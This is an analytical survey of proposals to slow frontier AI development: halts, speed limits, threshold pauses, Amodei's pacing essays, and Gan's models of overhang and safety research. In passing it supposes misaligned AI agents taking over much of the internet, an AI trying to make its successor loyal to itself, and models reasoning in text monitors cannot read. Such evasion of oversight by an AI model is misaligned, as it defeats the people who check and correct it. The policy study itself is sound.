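The halt comes first because the two governments need a rule they can verify quickly. They modify data centres so that the chips can run existing models but cannot train new ones. This halt is easier to check than a promise to train slowly, and it gives the governments time to set up the supervision a speed limit requires.

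During the second stage, the plan limits improvements in methods much more than growth in compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. Scher and colleagues' treaty, by contrast, could cap chip production. The extra chips would let AI do far more alignment research and more of the world's ordinary work, but if the deal collapsed, they would also make a race much faster. To discourage anyone from leaving the deal, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's compute.

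The two plans also differ on publication. Scher and colleagues would make it illegal to publish some research, while the AI Futures Project would make all AI research public. Full publication would let governments see what everyone was doing and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. It would also give companies less reason to look for better methods, as would the published safety share in the group's American proposal.

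In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open publication could spread a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader wanted legal restrictions like those on military radar research. One of the plan's authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but was open to them if there was enough political will and a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials shared a secret method of this kind, each government could run it without the other knowing.

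In the scenario, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by 2035, the economy doubles each year, and every American receives a dividend of around $1 million a year. These are some of the most speculative predictions in the plan, but they show how the plan differs from a halt at today's level, because people would receive many of AI's benefits before anyone built superintelligence.

The second pause starts when AI reaches a certain level of capability, so it would come earlier or later than 2035 if progress were faster or slower. If researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely. Someone would then have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, perhaps against the wishes of countries that wanted to resume. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the plan details how governments would track compute but contains no procedures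 for making decisions. This gap is serious because the plan's last two steps depend on such decisions.

A columnist in Semafor's *View* thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

### Why not stop now, or use the same limit throughout?

The AI Futures Project does not dismiss an immediate, long stop, which it calls Plan S. One author wrote in the LessWrong discussion that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. One reason for preferring Plan A is economic. Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers", but that people had to avoid the risks if they wanted to enjoy the growth.

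Another reason is doubt about how people would use several extra decades. Some supporters of a long stop would use them to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. The author who replied to them thought it almost impossible to raise the whole world's intelligence substantially within 30 years. Making only a few people more intelligent might not help, because they could also build dangerous AI faster. The world might become better prepared in some ways during a long stop, for instance if people developed good lie detectors or monitoring that protects privacy, but worse prepared in others.

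A long stop also requires a treaty that lasts. One reader understood the authors to expect that any treaty would eventually collapse, so delay would help only if alignment research advanced faster than capabilities in the meantime. If a stop at today's level collapsed after ten years, researchers would have spent those years working with comparatively weak models. This reasoning assumes that stronger models greatly help alignment research, which people who want to stop now tend to doubt.

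If a uniform limit lets companies always use the same share of their compute to improve models, most of the delay comes while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project objects to this because it wants the delay later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI can contribute more to safety research. In *AI 2040*, capability therefore stays at the top-expert level for about five of the eleven years between the deal and the restart.

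Some people who share the group's aims would choose a different limit. A Lightcone employee (Lightcone runs LessWrong) worked on the scenario for months but prefers either a long stop or a variant in which governments severely restrict the supply of compute but let methods improve. The employee thinks this variant might gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. One of Plan A's authors ranked the variant among about five alternatives that could compete with the plan.

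### A sequence for the United States alone

*AI 2040* puts the international deal before any serious regulation within the United States. A month after publishing it, the AI Futures Project proposed a sequence that the US government could begin by itself:

1. a temporary pause in improving frontier models;
2. either minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, or a lag on the models used for AI research;
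3. a ceiling on assessed risk.

The rules are ordered from easiest to hardest. The pause is a stopgap until auditors can check one of the two rules in the second step. The group recommends against using both of those rules. A lag would allow faster progress than compute shares at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, which is closer to the timing the group wants.

The group puts the risk ceiling last even though it considers this the best regime. Limits on compute or on the age of research models slow a company whether or not it is being careful. Suppose a company catches its AI trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Slowing down would probably help, but the company should withdraw the model until it has good safeguards. A risk ceiling would reward the company for withdrawing the model. It would also give companies a reason to adopt safer methods together, even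 ones ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's assessed risk.

But a government could use a biased assessment to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute apply equally to every frontier company, and violations would be clearer, so an official who took a bribe to ignore one would be easier to catch. The group also warns that a ceiling might do little for long-term alignment research, since assessors would look mainly at near-term risk. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping the minimum share for safety research after introducing the ceiling.

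The group would start with American rules rather than wait for an international regime, because China might follow the example and experience at home would help governments run a later agreement. It would replace the American rules with an international regime as early as possible. It recommends that companies and the government begin trials now, especially of a safety share of 5% to 20%.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would start with a threshold instead. They want the government to specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The threshold would trigger something like a speed limit rather than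 a halt. The researchers are not sure that slowing down would do more good than harm, so they recommend only preparations that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never came. They say their plan would be impossible to carry out without such preparations.

### Amodei's two essays

Anthropic's chief executive changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also worried about the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

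Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

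Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators matter to the other two steps because competitors won't trust a promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On China, he wanted to keep restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to prevent the theft and unauthorised copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

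*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, went further than the September essay, which did not ask companies to stop training. It outlined a law for frontier companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would include a speed limit and a form of threshold pause.

The speed limit would prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, so that people have time to study it. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is already testing a 14-day version.

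This is the same kind of rule as the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, but much weaker. The table uses METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Wait | Time horizon of the best permitted model, as a share of the frontier's |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 92% |
| 60 days | 68% |
| 90 days | 57% |
| 9 months | 18% |

Even after the longest wait Amodei suggests as a starting point, researchers would be using AI with more than half the frontier's time horizon. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI argued that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Legislators would also have to define "much more capable", or a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

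Amodei wants the government to be able to stop particular training runs. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or use one internally, and regulators could block either activity if they found an unacceptable risk. He does not ask legislators for a general pause in training, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. For the threshold pause, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute, but leaves it to a qualified agency to set them and suggests no values.

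Zvi Mowshowitz supports many of these ideas but doubts they would have much force. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he worries that companies could game the risk reports, and notes that embedded evaluators are not getting all the access an employee has, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. The fear that authoritarian states would get ahead would not apply in that case, so Amodei would have to rely on his other two reasons.

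Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, were more critical. They argued that regulating models case by case would fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, and that companies might continue as before with official approval. Their objection also applies to the risk ceiling their own organisation favours, unless its assessors can judge danger much more reliably.

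### Support, refusal and suspicion

Sam Altman agreed in September that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk backed Amodei too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would let models improve in private as quickly as before. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, also expressed support.

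President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But the White House later issued an accord on superintelligence that, by Amodei's account, recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The administration was therefore more willing to accept outside checks and contact with China than a slowdown.

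The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. That reading is understandable, since Amodei wants to keep the export controls. Under *AI 2040*, companies in many countries would catch up with the frontier, so China would have more to gain from an agreement, but the United States would have to give up much of its lead.

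Other critics suspected commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Karpf accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. After the second essay, one critic on social media accused Anthropic of missing its training schedule and presenting the delay as restraint.

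Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in late October, saying it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. The company therefore did not invent the security explanation for the essay, though it also had a commercial reason to reassure investors with it. Anthropic has meanwhile kept releasing stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay. Dianne Penn, one of its product managers, told CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

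Anthropic's lobbying is more damaging evidence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that the company has supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. In his essay, Amodei instead proposes leaving states largely free to adopt stricter rules and letting regulators stop training earlier. He has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities, but Bullock doubts that he will. Bullock wants someone to write a bill based on the essay so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

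## How each design changes the timetable of development

All three designs would change when a given level of capability arrives and how long developers take to get from one level to the next. Later arrival doesn't always mean more time at the dangerous levels. A year's halt might delay the most capable models by only a few months, and companies could then pass through the last levels faster than if nobody had stopped.

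Progress can speed up after a restriction because of overhang, the compute and methods that build up while a rule holds development back. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years. Factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding better methods by experimenting on small models. When the ban ends, companies can immediately attempt training runs that they would otherwise have reached in steps. According to *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, progress will speed up this way only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if they can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

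### An equation for the speed of progress

Gan's model of compute shares includes an equation that shows how much the chips alone could matter. The model covers the takeoff period. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and it rises at this rate:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

- dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises.
- K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months and so quadruples in a year.
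- x is the share of compute that goes into capability research, normally one half.
- ε measures how much extra compute speeds up research. Gan sets it at 0.5, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast.
- φ(F) is the help that AI gives to its own development. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast at F = 1 as at F = 0.

Gan sets the overall speed so that the takeoff period lasts 18 months if nobody slows down, as in the AI Futures Project's example. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which makes research about 2.8 times faster (the square root of eight). Better models make it another ten times faster, for a total of 28 times. Capability therefore takes 15.1 months to reach the halfway point, F = 0.5, but only 2.9 months to cover the rest.

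The halfway point is where AI makes research about 3.2 times as fast as it was at the start. This point has no special meaning outside the model.

### Four paths through the takeoff period

The same equation gives the timetable for other paths. Dividing both sides by φ(F) puts the capability terms on one side and the compute terms on the other. A company therefore needs the same total amount of compute-driven research to get from F = 0 to F = 1, whenever it does the work. With Gan's numbers, the speed of this research doubles every 12 months. In suitable units, a company at full speed has done 2^(t/12) − 1 units of research by month t. It needs 1.39 units to reach the halfway point and 1.83 to finish.

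**A 12-month halt at the start** means the company misses the one unit it would have done in the first year. It finishes when 2^(t/12) reaches 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, at month 23.2.

If research gets a quarter of its usual share throughout, it runs at half speed, because the square root of a quarter is a half. The company finishes in month 26.6, when 2^(t/12) reaches 1 + (2 × 1.83) = 4.66.

With **a 12-month pause at the halfway point**, the company stops in month 15.1 and restarts in month 27.1, when 2^(t/12) is 4.78. It still needs 0.44 units, so it finishes when 2^(t/12) reaches 5.22, in month 28.6.

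| Path | Design it resembles | Finish (month) | Months in lower half | Months in upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 18.0 | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| 12-month halt at the start | Full halt | 23.2 | 21.1 | 2.1 |
| Research share cut to a quarter of its usual size | Speed limit | 26.6 | 23.0 | 3.6 |
| 12-month pause at the halfway point | Threshold pause | 28.6 | 15.1 | 13.5 |

These are calculations from the model, not forecasts. All of them assume that compute keeps doubling every six months, even while development is stopped.

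The early halt lasts 12 months but delays the finish by only 5.2 months. The company restarts with four times as much compute, so its research is twice as fast, and it does what would have been its first year's work in seven months. It is still moving faster than it would have without the halt when it reaches the upper half, which it crosses in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. In this case, people would have about three and a half weeks less with the most capable models before the takeoff period ends, although the halt was meant to give them more time.

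Cutting the research share delays the finish by 8.6 months, but 7.9 of those months come in the lower half. By the time the company reaches the upper half, it has 2.5 times as much compute as it would have had there at full speed, which makes up for much of the cut. The AI Futures Project objects to constant compute shares for the same reason.

The late pause adds by far the most time in the upper half, but the company spends 12 of those 13.5 months at a single level. It then covers the rest of the upper half in 1.5 months, about half the usual time. A threshold pause therefore also creates an overhang, and progress speeds up right after the pause, when models are already powerful.

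### Slowing down late

A rule that takes effect late can add more time to the upper half than one that applies from the start, while delaying the finish less. Suppose the company goes at full speed to the halfway point, then cuts its research share to a quarter of its usual size. By Gan's equation, it finishes in month 20.5 and spends 5.4 months in the upper half. Making the same cut from the start delays the finish more than three times as long, and the company spends only 3.6 months in the upper half.

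The AI Futures Project's nine-month lag on research models has a similar effect without anyone having to identify the halfway point. In the equation, the lag replaces φ(F) with its value for the model of nine months earlier. At first this slows research by only about 17%, because models have not changed much in nine months. By the end, research runs at less than a quarter of the speed the newest model would allow with the same compute. The company finishes in month 25.6, after spending six months in the upper half. This agrees with the AI Futures Project's modelling of how a lag differs from compute shares.

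Adding months late in development can also be dangerous, because people live with a powerful model while they wait. Gan separates the danger of having a model in the world, which grows with time, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability rises. To isolate the effect of the timetable, Gan considers a pause in which safety researchers learn nothing. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, because the company waits with a fairly harmless model and then spends less time with dangerous ones. Starting the pause after month 12.8 raises the risk.

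This would be a surprising defence of overhang, since the faster late stage makes the early pause safer. But it depends on the assumption that advancing quickly is no more dangerous than covering the same distance slowly. Gan acknowledges that catching up after a pause could increase the risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to speed. Many people want to slow AI because they think fast progress leaves no time to notice and correct mistakes, so they would reject this assumption. The result also leaves out whatever safety researchers would learn, which is the main reason for a late pause.

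### Ways of restarting

How much a halt shortens the late stage depends on how quickly compute grows during the halt and how companies may use that compute afterwards. Each case in the next table starts with a 12-month halt.

| Compute during the halt | Research share after the halt | Finish (month) | Months in upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruples | Usual share at once | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| Doubles | Usual share at once | 26.4 | 2.5 |
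| Does not grow | Usual share at once | 30.0 | 2.9 |
| Quadruples | A quarter of the usual share for six months, half for six months, then all of it | 26.4 | 1.7 |
| Quadruples | Usual share to the halfway point, then a quarter of it | 25.1 | 4.0 |
| Quadruples | A quarter of the usual share until the finish | 30.0 | 2.9 |

Limiting chip production would reduce the overhang by slowing the growth of compute during the halt. If compute does not grow at all, the company resumes where it stopped, and everything happens exactly a year late. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow such a limit. The AI Futures Project's temporary pause would not impose one, and income from customers would give companies the money and a reason to buy more chips. A halt that costs the industry less may therefore leave a larger overhang.

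A gradual restart can make the late stage less safe than an abrupt one would. In the fourth row, the company returns to its usual research share over a year. It finishes three months later than after an abrupt restart, but compute continues to build up while its research is restricted. The last restriction ends in month 24, just before the company reaches the halfway point, and it completes the upper half in 1.7 months. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually instead of disappearing suddenly. The calculation suggests that regulators should tie the ceiling to capability as well as the calendar, and may have to tighten it as models become more powerful. In the fifth row, where they do so, the company finishes earlier but spends more than twice as long in the upper half.

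The last row follows what Gan calls the replay identity. A company that starts a year late has four times as much compute at each stage as it would have had at full speed. If it uses an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, it has exactly the same amount of research compute as on the old path:

½ × K = ⅛ × 4K

The company then reaches every level exactly 12 months late. In general, the permitted share is the usual share divided by the growth in compute during the halt. After a two-year halt, compute would be 16 times as large and the permitted share would be 1/32, or about 3%. If an auditor mistook research on another 3% of the company's compute for other work, the company could use twice the permitted compute for research.

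This replay rule frees three-eighths of the company's compute for other purposes. Gan's most cautious version spends the first year entirely on safety research and then gives safety all the compute that the replay does not need. Customers receive nothing until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received from the company's services. Another version uses a learning period of 7.5 months. Capability research then gets 21% of compute, safety research 40% and customers 39%, and the five-year loss falls to about 4%. These losses do not include the harm customers would suffer in a catastrophe.

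Replay restores the old timetable only if nothing but compute has changed. Suppose researchers also found methods during the halt that let each chip do three times as much useful research. The company would have to cut its share to 1/24, and if regulators left it at 1/8, research would run about 1.7 times as fast as on the old path. Regulators could not calculate the right share from the number of chips alone, so they would need to measure progress after the restart and adjust the share.

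### The case for expecting a large overhang

The AI Futures Project's numbers are more worrying than Gan's. The group estimates that a tenfold increase in compute makes the takeoff about five times faster, whereas in Gan's equation the same increase makes research only 3.2 times faster. To match the group's estimate, ε would have to be about 0.7. With that value and an 18-month takeoff period, a year's halt at the start would delay the finish by four months instead of 5.2.

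Under *AI 2040*, compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040. Forethought applies the group's estimate to this growth. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the takeoff would be about 25 times faster than without the extra chips, so a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the takeoff would be about 600 times faster, and the same process might take less than a day. These figures extend a rough estimate far beyond anything people have observed. At such speeds, something other than compute, such as the time an experiment takes, might well become the limit.

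Methods would accumulate too. In *AI 2040*, an international body decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, but anyone who later ignores the ban can still use them. Even a short halt could lose most of its effect this way. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month early halt delays the finish by only 1.3 months if researchers improve methods threefold during the halt and we count that improvement as three times as many chips.

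How much this matters depends partly on what would happen without a slowdown. Forethought points out that if AI is already almost certain to destroy humanity, a faster takeoff can make things only slightly worse. But if the risk was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a sudden takeoff, building up a huge stock of chips could create a new danger. People who are moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to fear overhang than people who are extremely worried.

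Forethought leans towards having governments stop adding chips and let methods improve slowly, the reverse of the AI Futures Project's approach. It thinks governments could easily add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres after building them. However, adding chips is probably a safer way to gain capability than changing methods, because developers short of compute may turn from large models that reason in readable text to smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Better methods are also more likely than chips to leak to covert projects. Forethought remains unsure which approach is safer.

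### The case for expecting a small one

Other technologies give little support to the idea that progress catches up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused progress and rapid growth then returned it to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but engineers kept improving aircraft engines. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, there were two years of very rapid progress. Speeds did not quite return to the earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

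Progress in optical cables also paused and then recovered rapidly, but the cause was technical, since the next generation needed three improvements at once. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, the researcher added that something similar might have happened to the US navy between the world wars, but not to the navies of the other great powers.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences imposed a temporary ban on experiments that combine DNA from different sources, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. Some have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before the ban. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled people, who may not return when it ends. And if a banned technology is a major market for one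 of its own inputs, that input will improve more slowly. This applies to AI, whose developers buy a large share of the most advanced chips, but hardly to record-breaking cars, which used almost none of the world's jet engines.

One reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses. This is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on the historical comparison. The argument about demand is also weaker for a pause that lets companies keep serving customers, because they would still need chips. It is strongest for a long halt that makes investors doubt that AI will ever become much more capable.

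OpenAI's sudden improvement in pretraining in 2026 may be an example from AI, if it came from a backlog that the company could use once it had solved its trouble with scaling up. But the obstacle was technical, as with optical cables, and OpenAI could keep experimenting throughout, which a strict halt would not allow.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong essay, argues that a pause that held back only one input might lead to a sharp jump afterwards, but that a real pause would probably slow several at once, including hardware production and the arrival of new researchers. A commenter replied that after a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much compute, which requires a fourfold improvement every year. The commenter's evidence was that one Nvidia graphics card was four times as good at running models as its predecessor, but the two cards came out about two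 years apart, which implies only an eightfold gain in three years.

Companies also need experience to use additional compute well. AI Impacts notes that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the company had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Existing models also generate income and useful data and help with research, so a company that has paused can't immediately catch up to where it would have been. Gan's equation includes the research help from better models, but it leaves out the lost income and data, the researchers who have left, and engineers' need for practice with larger systems.

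Chips may also accumulate more slowly than Gan assumes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build and that investors prefer to expand in stages. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice and the takeoff period still lasted 18 months, a one-year halt at the start would delay the finish by 7.6 months. The upper half would still shrink, from 3.5 months to 2.8, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on exceptionally fast compute growth.

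An early halt would be no more effective in a slower takeoff. If the takeoff lasted 36 months and compute continued to double every six months, a 12-month halt at the start would delay the finish by only two months, because most of the compute-driven research would happen later anyway. This assumes that compute grows 64-fold over three years, which may be harder to sustain than the eightfold growth in Gan's main scenario.

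A shortage of compute also slows the search for better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that methods improve only as fast as researchers can run experiments, which require compute. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, it estimates that slower growth in compute would delay AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. These dates are based on an older trend, in which the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months, and that length has since grown much faster. If a halt covers experiments as well as large training runs, chips may still accumulate, but researchers will develop far fewer new methods.

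## What alignment research gains from the added time

An added year helps alignment only through the safety work it allows, and two slowdowns of equal length can differ greatly in how much they allow. A co-author of *AI 2040* argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could do far more to prevent an AI takeover than ten years in which governments hold AI at a low level and researchers learn little that applies to later models.

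The same co-author has estimated the chance of a great future in three cases:

| Slowdown | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years, run well and along the lines of *AI 2040* | 95% |
| Ten years under a uniform cap on compute | 50% |
| None | 20% |

These figures are the judgment of one person, who helped design the plan with the highest score. They imply that running a slowdown well matters more (45 points) than having one at all (30 points). The uniform cap does not exempt safety research, because regulators in that scenario cannot tell it from capability research. The co-author thinks even this cap would probably be better than nothing, but is not sure. A badly run slowdown could use up political support or a lead over rivals, and leave more chips for the race that follows.

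### What turns time into safety effort

Alignment researchers need to study models that resemble the ones that will be dangerous. A decade of safety research before the transformer would have been mostly wasted, because developers then switched to a different kind of network. Results from today's models might not apply to a model that can plan for months or that reasons in a form people cannot read. This counts against a full halt at today's level, although Scher and colleagues' treaty would let governments approve some large training runs for safety evaluations. A threshold pause would give researchers much stronger models to study, but all at one level of capability. A speed limit would let them study each level in turn, but for less time.

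The co-author thinks alignment might need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at the speed of human researchers. Fitting 500 years of progress into a ten-year slowdown would require research to go 50 times faster, which people alone could hardly manage. A regulator who wants AI models to do this research must let companies run capable models for safety research while restricting their use for capability research.

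AI labour runs on chips, so safety research needs compute too. The returns may diminish quickly. In Gan's model, half of what a lab normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety, which is normally 5%:

speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

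A lab that raises the share of its compute used for safety to 25% learns 1.6 times as fast as usual, and one that uses all its compute for safety learns 2.7 times as fast. Gan chose these numbers as an illustration. If AI models can do research by themselves, each extra chip adds research labor, and the returns might be better.

A slowdown can also give developers room to use safer methods that need more compute. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people and automatic monitors can read. Developers may find that models reason more efficiently in long strings of numbers that nobody can read, and a company in a race would feel pressure to switch. Countries that had agreed to slow down could all ban the unreadable method and use more compute to reach the same capability. If the readable method needed ten times as much compute, and compute kept growing fourfold a year, 20 months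 of growth would make up the difference. This is one reason *AI 2040* lets compute grow during the slowdown, since a strict cap would push developers towards the unreadable method.

### Two sources of danger

Slowing down also has a cost in safety, because people live with powerful models for longer. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan uses the name state hazard for the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and it depends only on how far capability rises. The danger per month is

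λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

- h is the state hazard of the current model, per month.
- k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and speed is the number of units gained in a month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Every addition of 0.69 to S halves both dangers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that operating a model carries a 1% risk each month and that the next advance carries a 5% risk however long it takes. A company that makes the advance in three months runs a total risk of about 3 + 5 = 8%. If it takes six months, the risk is about 6 + 5 = 11%. The slower company is safer only if research in the extra three months cuts its total risk by more than about 27% (3 ÷ 11).

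Gan proves a general version of this. If safety research produces nothing, a company that permanently cuts the share of compute it uses for capability research makes a catastrophe more likely, because it spends longer at every level and still has to take every step. An early pause can avoid this increase in risk, but only because the company moves faster afterwards, as in the timetables above.

### What nobody has measured

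The value of a slowdown therefore depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan infers a figure from the AI Futures Project's judgments that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and that a regime in which outside assessors cap the risk would reduce this to about 40%. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. To produce that reduction, each month of research, at the usual 5% of compute, would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger, or about 64% over a year.

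The 75% is an input to the model, so the model's results are not evidence for it. Gan cites much lower estimates: a group of forecasters in 2022 put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by the end of the century at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5% to 10%. The 8.3% has no independent support either. Amodei believes that safety researchers get much more done with current models than with earlier ones, which is encouraging but does not give regulators a number they can use.

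### Six ways to use a year

With these inputs, Gan compares six rules for a lab in the takeoff period. Five of them delay development, and under each of these the longest delay to any level of capability is one year. The sixth moves compute from customers to safety research and causes no delay. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under each rule if research is as productive as Gan inferred, if it is a quarter as productive, and if it does nothing. At full speed, the chance is 75% in every column.

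| Rule | Inferred productivity | A quarter of it | Research does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares: 25% for safety, leaving 7.7% for capability research | 16% | 60% | 80% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Larger safety share taken from customers, no delay | 46% | 68% | 75% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
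| Ceiling on monthly risk | 65% | Over 99% | Development never finishes |
| 21-month lag on the models used for research | 68% | 87% | 92% |

A pause of the same length lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 percentage points if the lab moves its research compute to safety, but by only 12 if the lab just serves customers, because it then learns about safety at half its usual speed. The AI Futures Project's first option for the United States is a pause in which labs only serve customers. Moving compute to safety research without any delay does more good than that kind of pause, as long as the research works.

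The lag ranks last in the first column, although it adds a lot of time at high levels of capability. In Gan's version it moves no compute into safety research, so the lab spends extra months with dangerous models but learns only at its usual speed. Gan also lengthened the lag until it caused a year's delay, which made it much longer than the nine months the AI Futures Project proposes.

A ceiling on monthly risk does badly because it limits the risk in each month but not the total. In the first column, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. If their combined risk stayed at the limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. When research is weak, the lab must go very slowly to stay below the ceiling, and the small monthly risks add up. But Gan's lab can respond only by slowing down and moving the spare compute to safety.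 It cannot switch to safer training methods, an option that is part of the AI Futures Project's case for a ceiling.

Gan repeats the comparison under ten assumptions about safety research and how long the danger lasts. Minimum compute shares lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. The ceiling can raise the chance by up to 24 points or lower it by up to 74. It does best of all six rules if safety research speeds up as total compute grows, because the lab then does more research in each successive month of delay. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but the rules that move compute into safety research early are the most reliable.

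All these benefits would be smaller if the starting risk were lower. If it were 10%, the same proportional reduction would leave a risk of about 1.4% under the minimum compute shares, so the same year of delay would lower the risk by less than nine percentage points.

### Learning before developing

Gan gets a better result from a plan outside this comparison, the most cautious version of the replay rule, in which the lab spends its first year entirely on safety research. This plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe if research is as productive as Gan inferred, and 8% if it is only 69% as productive, the lowest productivity at which the plan keeps the danger below the ceiling throughout.

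The usual comparison figure, a 75% risk at full speed, assumes that alignment research is as productive as inferred. Less productive research would make full speed more dangerous too. At half the inferred productivity, Gan puts the risk at 94%.

If safety research is too unproductive, no plan can meet this ceiling while keeping the delay to one year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. At the inferred productivity, this takes about 17 months even if all compute goes to safety research. The lab has 30 months, 18 from the normal timetable and 12 from the delay, so it cannot learn enough in time if research is less than 57% (17 ÷ 30) as productive as inferred.

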